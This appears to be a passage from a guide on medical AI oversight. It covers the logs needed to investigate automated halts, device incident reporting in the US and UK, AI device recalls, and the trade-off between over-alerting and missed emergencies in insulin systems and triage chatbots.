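An inquiry into a halt, or into a failure to halt, needs a record that staff and software made at the time:

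| Question | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
| What information did the system have? | The data as it arrived, including missing values and the time of each reading. |
| Which system was it? | The versions of the software and its foundation model, with the instructions and settings in force. |
| What was it allowed to do? | Its permissions, the thresholds in use that day and who set them. |
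| What did it do? | Every output, order and message, including actions it withheld. |
| Who approved or took over? | The person's name, what the screen showed them and how long they spent on it. |
| Did the halt work? | When the trigger occurred, when the alert went out and when somebody accepted the case. |

The log can also hold a language model's written reasoning, though investigators should give more weight to the data and the actions. They also need the original records from outside the tool, because if the software copied a blood test result wrongly, its log will contain the wrong number.

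When a medical device may have caused a death, American hospitals must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which generally has 30 days to tell the FDA. British staff can report device problems to the country's medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. Many AI note-takers and general-purpose chatbots are not legally medical devices, so staff may report a serious mistake by one only in the hospital's own incident system.

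Staff may also not realise that software was involved. The doctor who finds the heart attack three hours late sees a delayed diagnosis, but may not know that a program set the patient's place in the queue. Incident forms could include a question about whether software influenced the decision, and the hospital could fill in the answer automatically from the log.

Reports of problems matter most in the first months after authorisation. A 2025 review in *JAMA Health Forum* of 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

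### The cost of stopping too often

People abandon or bypass a system that interrupts them constantly. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first automated insulin system on the American market, often asked users to check the sensor's accuracy and returned them to manual control when a reading looked doubtful. In a 2020 study of 92 young people, about 30% had stopped using the automated mode within six months, and many complained about the alarms and the work involved. Each interruption may have been sensible, but together they led some people to give up a treatment that controlled their glucose better than they could by hand.

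False referrals from a chatbot cause a similar problem. Suppose it has 10,000 conversations a month, 50 of which involve an emergency. A sensitive set of triggers catches 48 of the 50 but also sends 995 other people to an emergency department. A less sensitive set catches 45 and sends 199 others. The more sensitive set therefore catches three more emergencies but causes 796 more needless visits.

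The developer can combine these two options. Patients with clear danger signs could go straight to emergency care, while a nurse could call those with doubtful signs within ten minutes. At six minutes per call, calling the 799 people whom only the cautious triggers flag would take about 80 hours of nursing time a month, or roughly half of one full-time job. The calls would give the clinic a chance to find the three extra emergencies without sending the other 796 people to hospital.
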